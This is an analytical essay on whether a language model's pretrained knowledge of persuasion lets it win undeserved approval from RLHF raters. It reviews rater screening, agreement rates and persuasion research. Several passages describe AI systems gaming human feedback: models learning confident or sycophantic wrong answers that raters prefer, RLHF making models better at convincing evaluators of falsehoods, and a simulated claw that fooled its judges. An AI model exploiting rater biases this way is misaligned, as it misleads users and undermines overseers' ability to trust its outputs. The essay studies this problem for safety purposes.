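# Whether knowledge of how the public is persuaded helps a language model win approval from its feedback raters

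## What is the argument from the mismatch between the public and the raters?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict the next word across a very large body of mostly human-written text, a stage called pretraining. That text includes advertisements, sermons, campaign speeches and sales manuals, so a model that predicts it well has absorbed a good deal about what persuades people. Pretraining alone does not produce a usable assistant. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model at this stage tends to reproduce the patterns in its data, including harmful ones.

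Developers therefore add feedback training. Something scores the model's answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. When the scores come from people, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the people are raters, also called annotators or labelers. Most are contractors or subject experts working for an AI company or one of its suppliers. In one project, for example, raters following Lambert's (2023) *Comparison Labeling Instructions* read a prompt and two chatbot answers, then move a slider from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 8 (the second is much better) according to which is more helpful.

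Raters cannot score every answer that training generates, so developers use the raters' judgments to build a reward model, a second model that predicts the score a rater would give. The reward model supplies the scores from then on. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) writes the next step as a maximization. Training looks for the version of the language model whose answers have the highest average r̂(x), where r̂(x) is the reward model's score for an answer x, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model. This quantity has no term for truth, so truth counts only so far as the raters noticed it and the reward model learned the pattern from their judgments.

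Suppose someone asks whether boiling tap water removes lead. One answer states flatly that ten minutes at a rolling boil removes both lead and bacteria. Another says, correctly, that boiling kills germs but the lead probably stays in the water. A rater who does not know the chemistry and does not look it up may well prefer the first answer because it sounds more knowledgeable, and the reward model then learns to give slightly more credit for that tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that crowdworkers missed factual errors more often in assertive answers.

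### The worry

A model that knows from pretraining what persuades people could use that knowledge to win approval its answers do not deserve. Feedback training would then make the model more persuasive, whether or not its answers also improved.

A model can "know" what persuades people without planning to use it. During training, a model produces many versions of an answer, some surer in tone, some more flattering, some padded with detail. If the surer versions score higher, the algorithm makes them more common. Pretraining makes these versions available from the start, whereas a model that had no confident experts in its pretraining text would have to find their tone by chance. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) contains an early warning that a model whose evaluator checks carelessly might learn to give answers that look good but contain systematic flaws that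 exploit human biases.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives a more demanding version of the argument, in which the model knows enough about its own training to work out which behavior its supervisors want to see and which faults they will miss. The paper also recounts an experiment without language, in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked to the human judges as if it were grasping the ball. It had been taught nothing about people and learned to fool the judges by trial and error, so a lack of prior knowledge about raters does not by itself guarantee accurate scores.

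The skeptical argument responds to a claim in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Item 20 reads in part: "Human raters make systematic errors – regular, compactly describable, predictable errors." Random errors largely cancel out over many judgments, but systematic errors lean the same way each time and remain in the average. A reward model that fits the raters perfectly will reproduce these errors, because the best prediction of what raters say includes their mistakes. One can accept this observation and still doubt Yudkowsky's further conclusion that a powerful enough system maximizing such a signal would kill its operators.

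Recent data support the observation in part. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers attribute the inconsistency to people often answering without a settled opinion, or forming one on the spot from cues in the question. This does not establish that a model could cause such errors by writing persuasively.

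### The four premises

A skeptic can grant Yudkowsky that raters err in regular ways and still ask what would allow a model to predict those errors. Knowledge of people in general may be a poor guide to a screened contractor with a list of criteria and a quality check to pass. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. What a model learns about persuasion in pretraining concerns the general public.
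2. Raters differ from the public.
3. The differences remove most of the effect of tactics that work on the public.
4. The model has no cheap way to learn what works on raters instead.

The first premise is somewhat plausible, since most persuasive writing addresses buyers, voters or casual readers. But the same body of text also contains grant applications, legal briefs, referee reports and advice on pleasing examiners. Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), argues that a model cannot predict many kinds of text very accurately from crude statistics, so the pressure for accuracy leads it to learn deeper principles, including "intuitive psychology", which it can then apply in new situations. If she is right, the model has something closer to a general theory of how readers respond, which would apply to trained raters too.

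Whether raters differ from the public depends partly on what the developer wants from them. Coyne separates three roles. In the first, raters extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, so the developer should pick people likely to agree with the designers. In the second, raters provide evidence. The developer should pick people with relevant expertise for evidence on a question of fact, but ordinary members of the community will do for evidence on what the community thinks. In the third, raters have some authority to decide how the system behaves, like a small legislature, so the developer needs a random or representative sample of the population. A developer who selects raters for this third role is trying to remove the difference between raters and the public that the second premise depends on.

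Written instructions do not always make raters differ from the public either. Lambert's instructions told raters to choose "whatever answer you personally find more useful", which is roughly what a member of the public would do unprompted. Some feedback comes directly from the public, and for that share the second premise is false. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes ChatGPT asking its users to pick between two responses, and presumes that the choices go into a later reward model.

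The third premise is the one that needs measurement. Raters can differ from the public in age, country, schooling and pay and still respond to a confident tone exactly as everyone else does. A tactic is a feature of a message that raises acceptance without making the content more correct. The relevant measure is carry-over, the extent to which a tactic known to work on the public also raises the scores that trained or expert raters give.

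Low error rates among raters would not settle the matter, because an error rate applies only to a particular distribution of questions. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), makes this point about debates between AI systems before a human judge. Even if judges are wrong on only a small fraction of the questions people normally receive, the questions that a trained system steers them toward may fall almost entirely within that fraction. The same reasoning applies to rating. Raters who catch 95 of every 100 wrong answers in an ordinary sample miss five, and training makes answers like those five more common. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) extends the argument to AI-written safety research, where optimization pressure concentrates the mistakes among those that human reviewers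 are least likely to catch.

As for the fourth premise, a model has at least two possible sources of information about its raters. It may infer who they are from what it has read. In a talk, *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra imagines a model guessing that its developer has probably hired crowdworkers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and that they will prefer whatever matches their idea of how an AI should behave. Her 2022 essay compares such a model to an English major who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading of essays. These are conjectures about capable future systems, as the essay acknowledges of its own scenario. The other source is the feedback itself. A model can learn a little from each score about what raters reward, and the developer pays for the scores in any case, so the fourth premise depends heavily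 on the word "cheap".

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The premises can support two conclusions, and someone who accepts the first can easily assume the second. The weak conclusion is that pretrained knowledge of persuasion would help a model less in winning raters' approval than in winning the public's. The strong conclusion is that the danger of a model gaining undeserved approval this way is negligible.

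Suppose a confident tone raises the public's acceptance of wrong answers from 30% to 50%, but raises trained raters' acceptance only from 10% to 14%. The tactic is then one-fifth as effective on the raters, so the weak conclusion is true. But the raters still accept confident wrong answers more often than hesitant ones, and reinforcement learning can build on a small, steady advantage over many rounds of training. To establish the strong conclusion, a skeptic would have to show that the model does not learn rater-specific tactics during training, and also that either carry-over is close to zero or something else in training penalizes the tactic more than the raters reward it. The weak conclusion requires only the first two premises and a modest reduction in effect. It can hold even if the fourth premise fails, because a model that learns its raters' weaknesses from feedback did not learn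 them from pretraining.

### The opposite reading

The same differences could make raters easier to mislead. Casper and colleagues attribute some rater errors to limited time, lapses in attention and lack of interest, and note that evaluators paid per example have a reason to take less care. Some may hand the work to a chatbot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) gave human evaluators three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. They reported that RLHF made models better at convincing the evaluators of wrong answers, though other researchers dispute this result.

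The person who asked about lead in the water may have old pipes and a small child, and so good reason to check the answer with the water company. The rater isn't affected by a wrong answer and has more comparisons to get through. Similarly, someone who asks for code will run it and see if it fails, while a rater working to a time limit may only read it. On this reading, the second premise is true, because raters do differ from the public, but the third is wrong about the direction of the effect, because the differences make a confident tone more effective. But users are often careless too, and nobody gives them guidelines or checks their votes. Whether a confident tone works better on raters or on the public probably depends on the task and on how the developer pays and supervises the raters.

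### Who holds the argument

Few authors defend the whole argument, but its parts appear separately, mostly in writing with some other purpose. For example, when critics described RLHF as relying on hasty judgments by random online workers, a defender replied that the raters for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by searching the web, were screened and given long instructions. This reply supports the second premise, but it supports the third only if screening and instructions make raters harder to persuade.

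Another part of the argument appears in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a criticism of Wen and colleagues by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll. They call annotator feedback "importantly different from user feedback" and doubt that the experiment shows much about how far standard training on annotators produces misleading answers. They do not draw the strong conclusion, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead. They say this has already happened in deployed products through user feedback.

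Proposals for better raters rely on something like the third premise. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, multiple examples and a trained, knowledgeable group of annotators as a partial remedy for judgments formed on first impressions. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people judging AI output, proposes training models to copy how the most successful judges work. UK AISI asks whether developers could give more weight to raters' confident ratings, and describes pairing judges with an AI assistant. Another option is to pay raters for accuracy, which would remove the reason to hurry that comes with pay per item. All of these proposals assume that a rater's susceptibility can change, which implies that it is not negligible now.

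The closest thing to a direct reply to Yudkowsky is a comment in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, a 2022 collection of views from eight members of that company's safety staff. One of them mostly agreed with item 20 but called it misleading, because a major hope is to make the oversight process smarter than the model, so that the model can't easily exploit the systematic errors in that process. Another accepted the wording and was unsure whether enough self-correction could be built into the parts of human feedback that matter most. The oversight described in the first comment would have to work even against a model that knew its raters well, a case that the fourth premise rules out.

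## Who rates model outputs, and under what conditions?

The second premise of the skeptical argument is that raters differ from the public. Some of the most detailed accounts of raters describe projects at OpenAI and Anthropic from 2021 and 2022. These accounts are dated, but they include details that are hard to find for any current model, such as how long a comparison took and what could get a rater dismissed.

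### Three early groups of raters

Fifty-six contractors supplied data for WebGPT, OpenAI's web-searching model (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). Ten came from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and supplied about a quarter of the data. The other 46 came from Surge AI, a data-labeling company. Most had at least an undergraduate degree. Candidates first did a paid trial lasting a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. Contractors also received a video and a detailed instruction document. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than per item, so they could not earn more by rushing.

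Contractors took about ten minutes on average to compare two answers to a question. They read the question, nearly always from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and flagged it if it made no sense. They then read the first answer, rated how trustworthy its references were, and marked each claim for relevance and for how well the references supported it. After doing the same for the second answer, they compared the two on several points and finally rated overall usefulness.

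For most of the project, though, the researchers required the whole procedure only 10% of the time. Otherwise, contractors could skip everything except the final rating. The researchers used only that rating in training, after merging "much better" with "better". The claim-by-claim marking could therefore affect the model only by making contractors think harder before giving the final rating.

The instructions also did not require contractors to research independently whether an answer was true, because Nakano and colleagues thought this would be difficult and subjective. Contractors instead judged whether each claim was "supported", meaning that a reliable reference backed it up or that it was common knowledge. For the answer that says boiling tap water removes lead, a WebGPT contractor did not have to look up the chemistry, but did have to notice if the answer cited nothing for the claim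 or cited a bad page. The guidelines put unsupported information first among the criteria, ahead of whether the answer dealt with the question. A member of the public would probably not choose that order, so the contractors did differ from the public on this point.

The group was also very small. Five contractors supplied around half of the data, so the model learned largely what they preferred. Five people are too few to represent the public, or contractors in general.

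InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, had about 40 raters. According to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), OpenAI hired them through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, onboarded them and wrote detailed instructions for each task. The screening was stricter than WebGPT's in one respect. Coyne writes that OpenAI compared candidates' rankings of answers with its researchers' own and used 75% agreement as a soft cutoff. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored, and assessed their own ability to recognize speech that different groups would find sensitive. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that researchers screen labelers this way because even educated people with excellent English may not judge answers as the researchers intend.

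After hiring raters, the InstructGPT researchers answered their questions about borderline cases in a shared chat room. The researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

Anthropic's early crowdworkers had much more freedom. The company did not filter them by agreement, though it banned a few whose work was very poor. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the company reasoned that people who write well might also be better judges of which answers are helpful or harmless. It let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as good value for money as a smaller, more heavily checked one.

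These workers also held the conversations they rated. In their interface, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces, a worker talked with the model and then chose between two possible replies. Lambert notes that it is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies, since a model may simply agree with whatever that person has said. For example, a worker who mentions distrusting nuclear power and then sees one reply that shares this distrust is in the same position as an ordinary user. WebGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to strangers' questions, so the model usually had no stated opinion of theirs to agree with.

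Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's raters were representative of the people who now use chatbots. *Ethics and Persuasion* reports that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and that Anthropic's were largely white. These figures give some support to the second premise, but we can infer little from them about how easily either group could be persuaded.

### The dispute over WebGPT's contractors

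People who follow RLHF closely have disagreed about how much the screening and manuals matter. The defender who pointed to WebGPT's screened raters was a leader of that project, replying online to a critic who had described RLHF in practice as hiring workers from Mechanical Turk and having them think about the task for a few seconds. The project leader called this mostly wrong. He cited the contractors' education, the trial in which their work was checked, the ten minutes they spent on each comparison, their 17-page manual and the help they got from the model's citations. He estimated that about a third of all the effort on WebGPT went into the difference between the critic's picture and the real process, or two-thirds counting the work on citations. He said low-quality feedback did exist, but mostly in experiments about something else.

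The critic conceded that "seconds" was wrong and that a roughly hundredfold difference in time was important, but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Many Mechanical Turk workers also have degrees and receive long manuals. In the critic's experience with surveys, people hired through Upwork did no better than Mechanical Turk workers. The critic now described the raters as workers with perhaps half an hour of training who spend a few minutes on each item.

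The published details support the project leader on some points. A trial of a few hours is much longer than half an hour of training. The critic also mistakenly thought Scale AI was one of WebGPT's suppliers. WebGPT used Surge AI, while Scale AI supplied labelers for InstructGPT. But the 17-page manual is less impressive because contractors could skip most of the procedure nine times out of ten. Neither side offered a test comparing screened contractors with ordinary crowdworkers on the same answers, which would settle the matter.

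The critic's remark about education also helps the skeptical argument, though the critic probably did not intend it to. The second premise compares raters with the public, and crowdworkers are only part of the public. If most crowdworkers are educated and used to following long instructions, they may differ from the average reader too, and the premise could be true of cheap raters as well as expensive ones.

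### What raters have to decide

A rater's task depends on the question as well as on the training. Coyne's three roles (extending the designers' judgments, giving evidence, and exercising some authority over the system) call for different wording. A rater who is asked "Which best fits company policy?" has to rule as the company would. One who is asked "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" gives evidence about a fact. One who is asked whether the system should be able to produce a certain output at all has some say in how it behaves. A developer can also ask which answer the rater prefers, but Coyne points out that the reply may then be evidence only of that preference.

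A rater who says the confident answer about lead is true has made a factual error, but one who prefers it and reports that preference has made no mistake. Someone applying company guidelines that penalize unsupported claims might mark it down while privately finding it the more convincing of the two. A persuasive tone therefore affects each kind of rating differently, and it probably has the most influence where the developer asks only for a preference.

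Knowing how the public is persuaded probably helps a model least when raters answer narrow questions. In 2022, raters working for DeepMind judged whether answers broke specific rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Coyne treats this as a request for evidence, since whether an answer offers financial advice is close to a matter of fact. A warm, confident tone does not make financial advice harder to recognize. *A Survey of Large Language Models* describes a related method in which labelers answer questions that researchers have written to cover their chosen criteria. These questions resemble today's rubrics, though how much rubrics change a rater's judgment is a separate question.

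Many instructions are much vaguer. InstructGPT's labelers were told to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that a labeler could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own understanding of the words. Different labelers will settle on different readings, and the reward model will learn from a mixture of them, a result he calls fragmentation. He suggests that this may partly explain why raters often agree so little. A rater who is unsure what the developer wants may also choose the answer they like better, as an untrained person would.

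Some projects give raters conflicting roles. Coyne gives the example of a Slack channel where Anthropic staff and crowdworkers discussed hard cases. Anthropic wanted the workers' independent judgments, but the channel mixed them with the company's own. He grants that Anthropic may have needed the channel to keep the work going.

In other projects, the developer wants to keep the public's reactions. Coyne cites jury learning, a method tested on toxic online comments, which models each annotator separately and lets the developer choose which groups determine the verdict and in what proportions. A representative jury would also reproduce the public's weakness for a confident tone.

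### Quality checks and what agreement measures

Developers mainly check raters by comparing their answers with "gold" answers written by the researchers, or by measuring how often raters agree with one another. WebGPT's researchers did both. They completed around 100 comparisons themselves, gave the same ones to every contractor, and found that contractors agreed with them 74% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. If one person rated two answers as equal and the other preferred one of them, the researchers counted it as half an agreement.

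*Ethics and Persuasion* reports agreement rates of 76% for the annotators OpenAI selected in its work on GPT-3 and 63% for Anthropic's annotators. OpenAI screened its annotators for agreement and Anthropic did not, which may explain the gap, but the tasks also differed. The paper also mentions a project that relied on a "super group" of annotators whose judgments closely matched those of experts.

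An agreement rate of 73% would mean that each rater picks the better answer about five times in six, assuming that one of the two answers really is better, that all raters are equally likely to pick it, and that they make their mistakes independently. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.73 when p is about 0.84. An agreement rate of 63% would correspond to being right about three times in four, and raters who guessed at random would still agree half the time.

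The assumption that raters err independently matters most here, and persuasion would break it. Suppose that in 20 of 100 comparisons a confident tone leads both raters to the same wrong answer. All 20 count as agreements, so the tone raises the agreement score while making the raters less accurate.

Checking raters against gold answers has a similar gap. It removes careless raters and those with unusual tastes, and gives the rest a reason to think about what the researchers would say, but it cannot detect a mistake that the researchers also make. If the researchers also prefer a fluent, well-organized answer to an awkward correct one, a rater who picks the correct one will score worse. These checks are much better at removing random errors than the kind Yudkowsky complained about, which lean the same way each time.

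Guidelines can also introduce systematic errors. *Ethics and Persuasion* cites research on instruction bias, in which annotators pick up patterns from the instructions that a dataset's creators wrote. Such patterns would make raters differ from the public, as the second premise says, but a model could also learn them because they are regular.

A high agreement score is not always desirable. Coyne argues that a developer who wants to know what a population prefers should expect raters to disagree and not treat this as a fault.

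### How developers buy ratings now

By 2026, rating had become an industry. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models, usually through intermediary companies. The developer and the company first agree on instructions, which are often intricate, with many priorities and special cases. In a typical contract, the data then arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks serve partly to calibrate the raters, and developers discard more of the early data. Lambert puts a smaller contract at around $500,000.

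Specialist raters are scarce, so buyers who want ratings in mathematical reasoning or programming have to reserve the work weeks ahead. Lambert also says that much of the other human work now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the edge of what models can do. This fits a move from general crowdworkers to subject experts, although he gives no figures for how many of each developers employ. For some subjects, developers can score responses without asking raters to compare them. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check which response reached it, and elsewhere developers often have a language model do the scoring.

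An expert rater may not have an easier job than the crowdworkers of 2022. Developers prefer ratings of the current model's own answers, because ratings of another model's answers are less useful for training. As the model improves, the rater sees better answers with subtler faults. The rater also has to choose between answers, and Lambert stresses that the chosen one is often only the better of the two, and that both may be wrong. A mathematician may have to choose between a proof with a gap and a proof that relies on a false lemma. Presentation could easily influence that choice, even for someone who would accept neither proof.

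Using an intermediary also affects the guidance labelers get. InstructGPT's labelers could ask questions of the researchers who had written their instructions, but a freelancer working for a data company may have only the company's documents. Flannery (2025), in *One BIG problem with RLHF/post training*, describes freelance work in 2024 for a well-known AI training company whose onboarding material was often badly written. He blames the documents and the outsourcing firms, not the labelers, for the problems he saw. This is one person's account, but Lambert, who writes from the buyer's side, also criticizes data companies, reporting that they have repeatedly failed to deliver what they had agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

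Lambert notes that the criteria developers think to give their raters often omit sycophancy, the habit of flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of the truth. A rater can therefore follow even good guidelines in full and still reward sycophantic answers.

### What developers do not disclose

How far the second premise holds for any particular model in 2026 depends on facts that companies mostly don't disclose. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. As of 2026, he writes, nobody has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public sets of human preferences for released models come from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project. Outsiders also don't know how much of the feedback used to train the latest models came from people rather than AI.

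Coyne finds that when companies describe their raters in technical reports, they often justify their choices about them only partly or implicitly, or not at all. In Matteo Wong's 2023 *Atlantic* article, *America Already Has an AI Underclass*, critics accuse technology companies of deliberately playing down the importance of human feedback. One of them, Luccioni, suggests that the motive is commercial, because a machine seems less magical once customers know how many people helped to make it.

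A single company may also use very different groups of raters. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post, says that OpenAI paid $50 an hour to some people it recruited through an online group called Bountied Rationality. It also says that from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of snippets of text, some describing extreme violence and abuse, to an outsourcing firm in Kenya for labeling. If both claims are right, OpenAI's raters differ greatly in their pay and work. A skeptic who assumes that raters are well-paid experts with rubrics may therefore be right about only part of a model's training data.

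### Public voters as a comparison

The clearest contrast with paid raters is the voters on Arena, a public website for comparing models that was formerly called Chatbot Arena and is also known as LMArena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two models side by side, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Nobody trains the voters or gives them criteria. They choose their own questions, so they may care about the answer more than a contractor does, but they may also have asked because they don't know the answer.

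Chatbot users, who have no training as raters, also give feedback when they choose between two replies or click a thumbs-up. Lambert says some applications train directly on these choices and others use them only to compare models, so the share of the data for which the second premise fails varies by product.

The table sets the paid groups beside Arena's voters. A dash means that the works discussed above give no time per item.

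| Group | Selection and training | Expertise | Time per item | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT contractors, 2021 | Paid trial of a few hours, with manual checks; instruction video | Usually an undergraduate degree or higher | About 10 minutes per comparison, at hourly pay | Long manual; most steps optional 90% of the time |
| InstructGPT labelers, 2022 | Screening for agreement with researchers; onboarding | Tested skill with sensitive prompts | – | Detailed instructions; researchers answered questions in a chat room |
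| Anthropic crowdworkers, 2022 | Selection for quality of conversation; few dismissals | Strong writing | – | Own interpretation of "helpful" and "harmless" |
| Data companies' workforces, 2026 | Calibration during the first weeks of a contract | Specialists for mathematics and programming | – | Intricate documents of uneven quality |
| Arena voters | None | Whatever the visitor happens to know | Up to the visitor | None |

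## Is giving a high rating the same as being persuaded?

A contractor comparing the two answers about lead in tap water can score the wrong one higher without believing it, perhaps because its layout is neater or time is running out. Guidelines can also lead a rater to mark down an answer that they find convincing. A model's score therefore doesn't always show whether it persuaded the rater.

The first premise of the skeptical argument is that what a model learns about persuasion in pretraining concerns the general public. Much of that material also concerns outcomes other than ratings, such as purchases in sales manuals and votes and opinions in campaign research. If changing minds and earning high ratings depend on different features of a message, knowing how to do the first may help little with the second, whoever the raters are.

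### What persuasion researchers measure

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults talk with language models about political issues. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with a policy statement on a 100-point scale. The researchers compared people whose model had argued for the statement with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

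The researchers gave the models one of eight strategies. An instruction to use facts and evidence worked best and moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's own experiences. Information about the individual participant added less than half a point on average.

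Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single 200-word message written by the same model, so the message moved opinion by about 7 points. Raters usually read a finished answer, so this smaller figure fits their situation better.

The researchers also trained a reward model, but it predicted changes in belief instead of raters' scores. Using it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn made two open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of their claims that were accurate by 2.2 points. A developer trying to make a persuasive model would want this kind of reward model, which ordinary RLHF does not produce.

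A later set of experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with debating champions and professional fundraisers. Both the models and the experts tried to persuade people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. The results therefore do not show that experts are easy to persuade, though the title could be misread that way. The nearest evidence on that point is that the models' lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, against 7.0 among those who knew less). But that lead is a difference between two kinds of persuader, and a well-informed survey participant is not an expert.

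The models moved opinion by about 14 points and the debaters by about 8. When the researchers made the models write short messages at human speed, the models no longer outperformed debaters who had received extra coaching. The restricted models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

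Participants also rated their conversation partners, which is closer to what feedback raters do. Restricting the models lowered their ratings by about 12 points each for strength of argument and for how much participants felt they had learned, but by only about 6 points for enjoyment. Making many claims therefore went with higher ratings as well as changed opinions. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the partner had lied or made things up. However, these people were chatting about politics, and a contractor who has to mark whether each claim is supported might notice more.

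Among people the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, the models' effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop matters a great deal to a political campaign, but a rater submits a score within minutes, so a tactic can still influence training even if its effect wears off by the next morning.

### Rated persuasiveness and actual persuasiveness

People who design health campaigns often choose messages by showing drafts to members of the target audience and asking which seems most convincing. In a 2018 review of 151 pairs of messages, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe found that the higher-rated message was actually more effective in only 58% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between how messages ranked by rating and how they ranked by actual effectiveness was about −0.05, effectively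 zero.

An earlier meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (2007), reports a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people think a message is and their attitudes, and concludes that such ratings are useful for designing campaigns. This seems to contradict O'Keefe's result, but both can be correct because the 2007 figure compares people and O'Keefe's compares messages.

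Suppose two people see advertisement A and two others see advertisement B. Each person rates the advertisement and then how strongly they intend to quit smoking, both out of 10.

| Advertisement | Ratings | Average rating | Intentions to quit | Average intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 and 8 | 7 | 5 and 7 | 6 |
| B | 5 and 7 | 6 | 6 and 8 | 7 |

Across the four people, the correlation between rating and intention is 0.6. But A has the higher average rating and B has the stronger effect, so a designer who chose by rating would pick the wrong advertisement. The correlation could arise even if neither advertisement had any effect, because smokers who already plan to quit tend to find anti-smoking advertisements convincing and are also more likely to quit.

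*Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* reports that, in studies of messages that appeal to fear, the data fit better if judging a message favorably leads to persuasion than if the reverse is true. Even if this is true of individuals, it may not help a designer predict which of two messages will work better.

People's opinions of a message are generally a poor guide to its effects, but this does not seem to be because persuasion is impossible to predict. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which draws on 317 studies, finds that messages that do better at changing attitudes also tend to do better at changing intentions and behavior. Exceptions include earlier work, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026, in which the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and on political action were uncorrelated.

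This helps the skeptic's case. If the near-zero correlation also held for ratings of chatbot answers, a model that chose the version of an answer most likely to change minds would do little better than chance at choosing the one raters score highest. Much of what it had learned from successful advertisements and speeches would then be useless for winning approval.

A model can get a high score without changing anyone's mind. Ratings may depend on common beliefs about what makes writing convincing, even if those beliefs are wrong. Pretraining text contains plenty of evidence of these beliefs, including book reviews, marked essays, writing advice and votes on forum posts. Learning from this text how people judge writing could help a model predict what raters will like. This is an inference, since O'Keefe's review covered persuasive messages and not chatbot answers, but it suggests that the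 skeptic's first premise is about the wrong part of what a model learns.

The same finding also weakens part of the original worry, because training a model on ratings may make its answers look more convincing without making it better at changing what users believe. That could still do harm. Someone who asks about lead in their water, for example, may have no prior belief to change and may accept an answer because it looks right.

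Ratings and persuasion sometimes rise together. In the 2026 experiments, more claims were associated with both higher ratings and greater persuasion. In the last experiment, a model raised donations to a charity by about 21 pence out of a possible £1, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers, and participants rated the model higher on all 14 questions about its appeal. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. O'Keefe's figure is an average over many kinds of message, and it may not hold when messages differ greatly in how much information they contain.

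### What theories of persuasion predict for a rater

Two theories from social psychology explain when people examine a message carefully and when they rely on its surface. One is the elaboration likelihood model, in which "elaboration" means thinking about the content. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) describes two routes by which a message can change an attitude. On the central route, a person examines the arguments, compares them with what they already know, and accepts or rejects the conclusion on that basis. On the peripheral route, the person relies on a cue that takes little thought, such as the speaker's credentials. Macmillan's textbook account, *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, explains that careful thought requires both motivation and ability, so a person who lacks either will rely more on cues.

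The heuristic-systematic model, developed by Shelly Chaiken, also separates careful (systematic) thinking from reliance on simple rules (heuristics). Its rules include "experts know best" and "argument length equals argument strength". Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, explain how a person decides when to stop thinking:

1. People prefer the least effort that will do, so they readily use simple rules.
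2. They also want a certain level of confidence in their judgment, called the sufficiency threshold.
3. If their actual confidence is below the threshold, there is a confidence gap, equal to desired confidence minus actual confidence.
4. If simple rules close the gap, they stop. If not, they think more carefully until the gap closes or they run out of time or ability.

For example, a rater who wants to be 70% sure may feel 75% sure after noticing that one answer sounds more knowledgeable, and will submit the rating. If the job required 90%, the rater would not yet be sure enough and might look up whether boiling removes lead. The theory concerns how confident people feel, so a rater can reach the required confidence and still be wrong.

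Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested the distinction on American university students. They read an interview in which a likable or unlikable administrator gave two or six arguments for a proposal, such as a change to the academic calendar. Some students expected to discuss the same topic at a later session, and others a different topic. Those who expected to discuss the same topic changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not the administrator was likable. Among the other students, opinion change depended on the administrator's likability but not on the number of arguments.

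A chemist who rates answers about drinking water for a data company might have four minutes for each pair. The chemist knows enough to examine the answers but has little time and no personal stake, since someone else will drink the water. Both theories predict that tone and length will influence the chemist more in this job than when checking the water at home.

Under the heuristic-systematic model, expertise can also give raters less reason to check a response, because they may start out closer to the level of confidence they want. But a chemist will recognize some false claims immediately. Surface features should therefore influence experts most when an error is hard to spot quickly, such as one in a long calculation or in a claim just outside their specialty.

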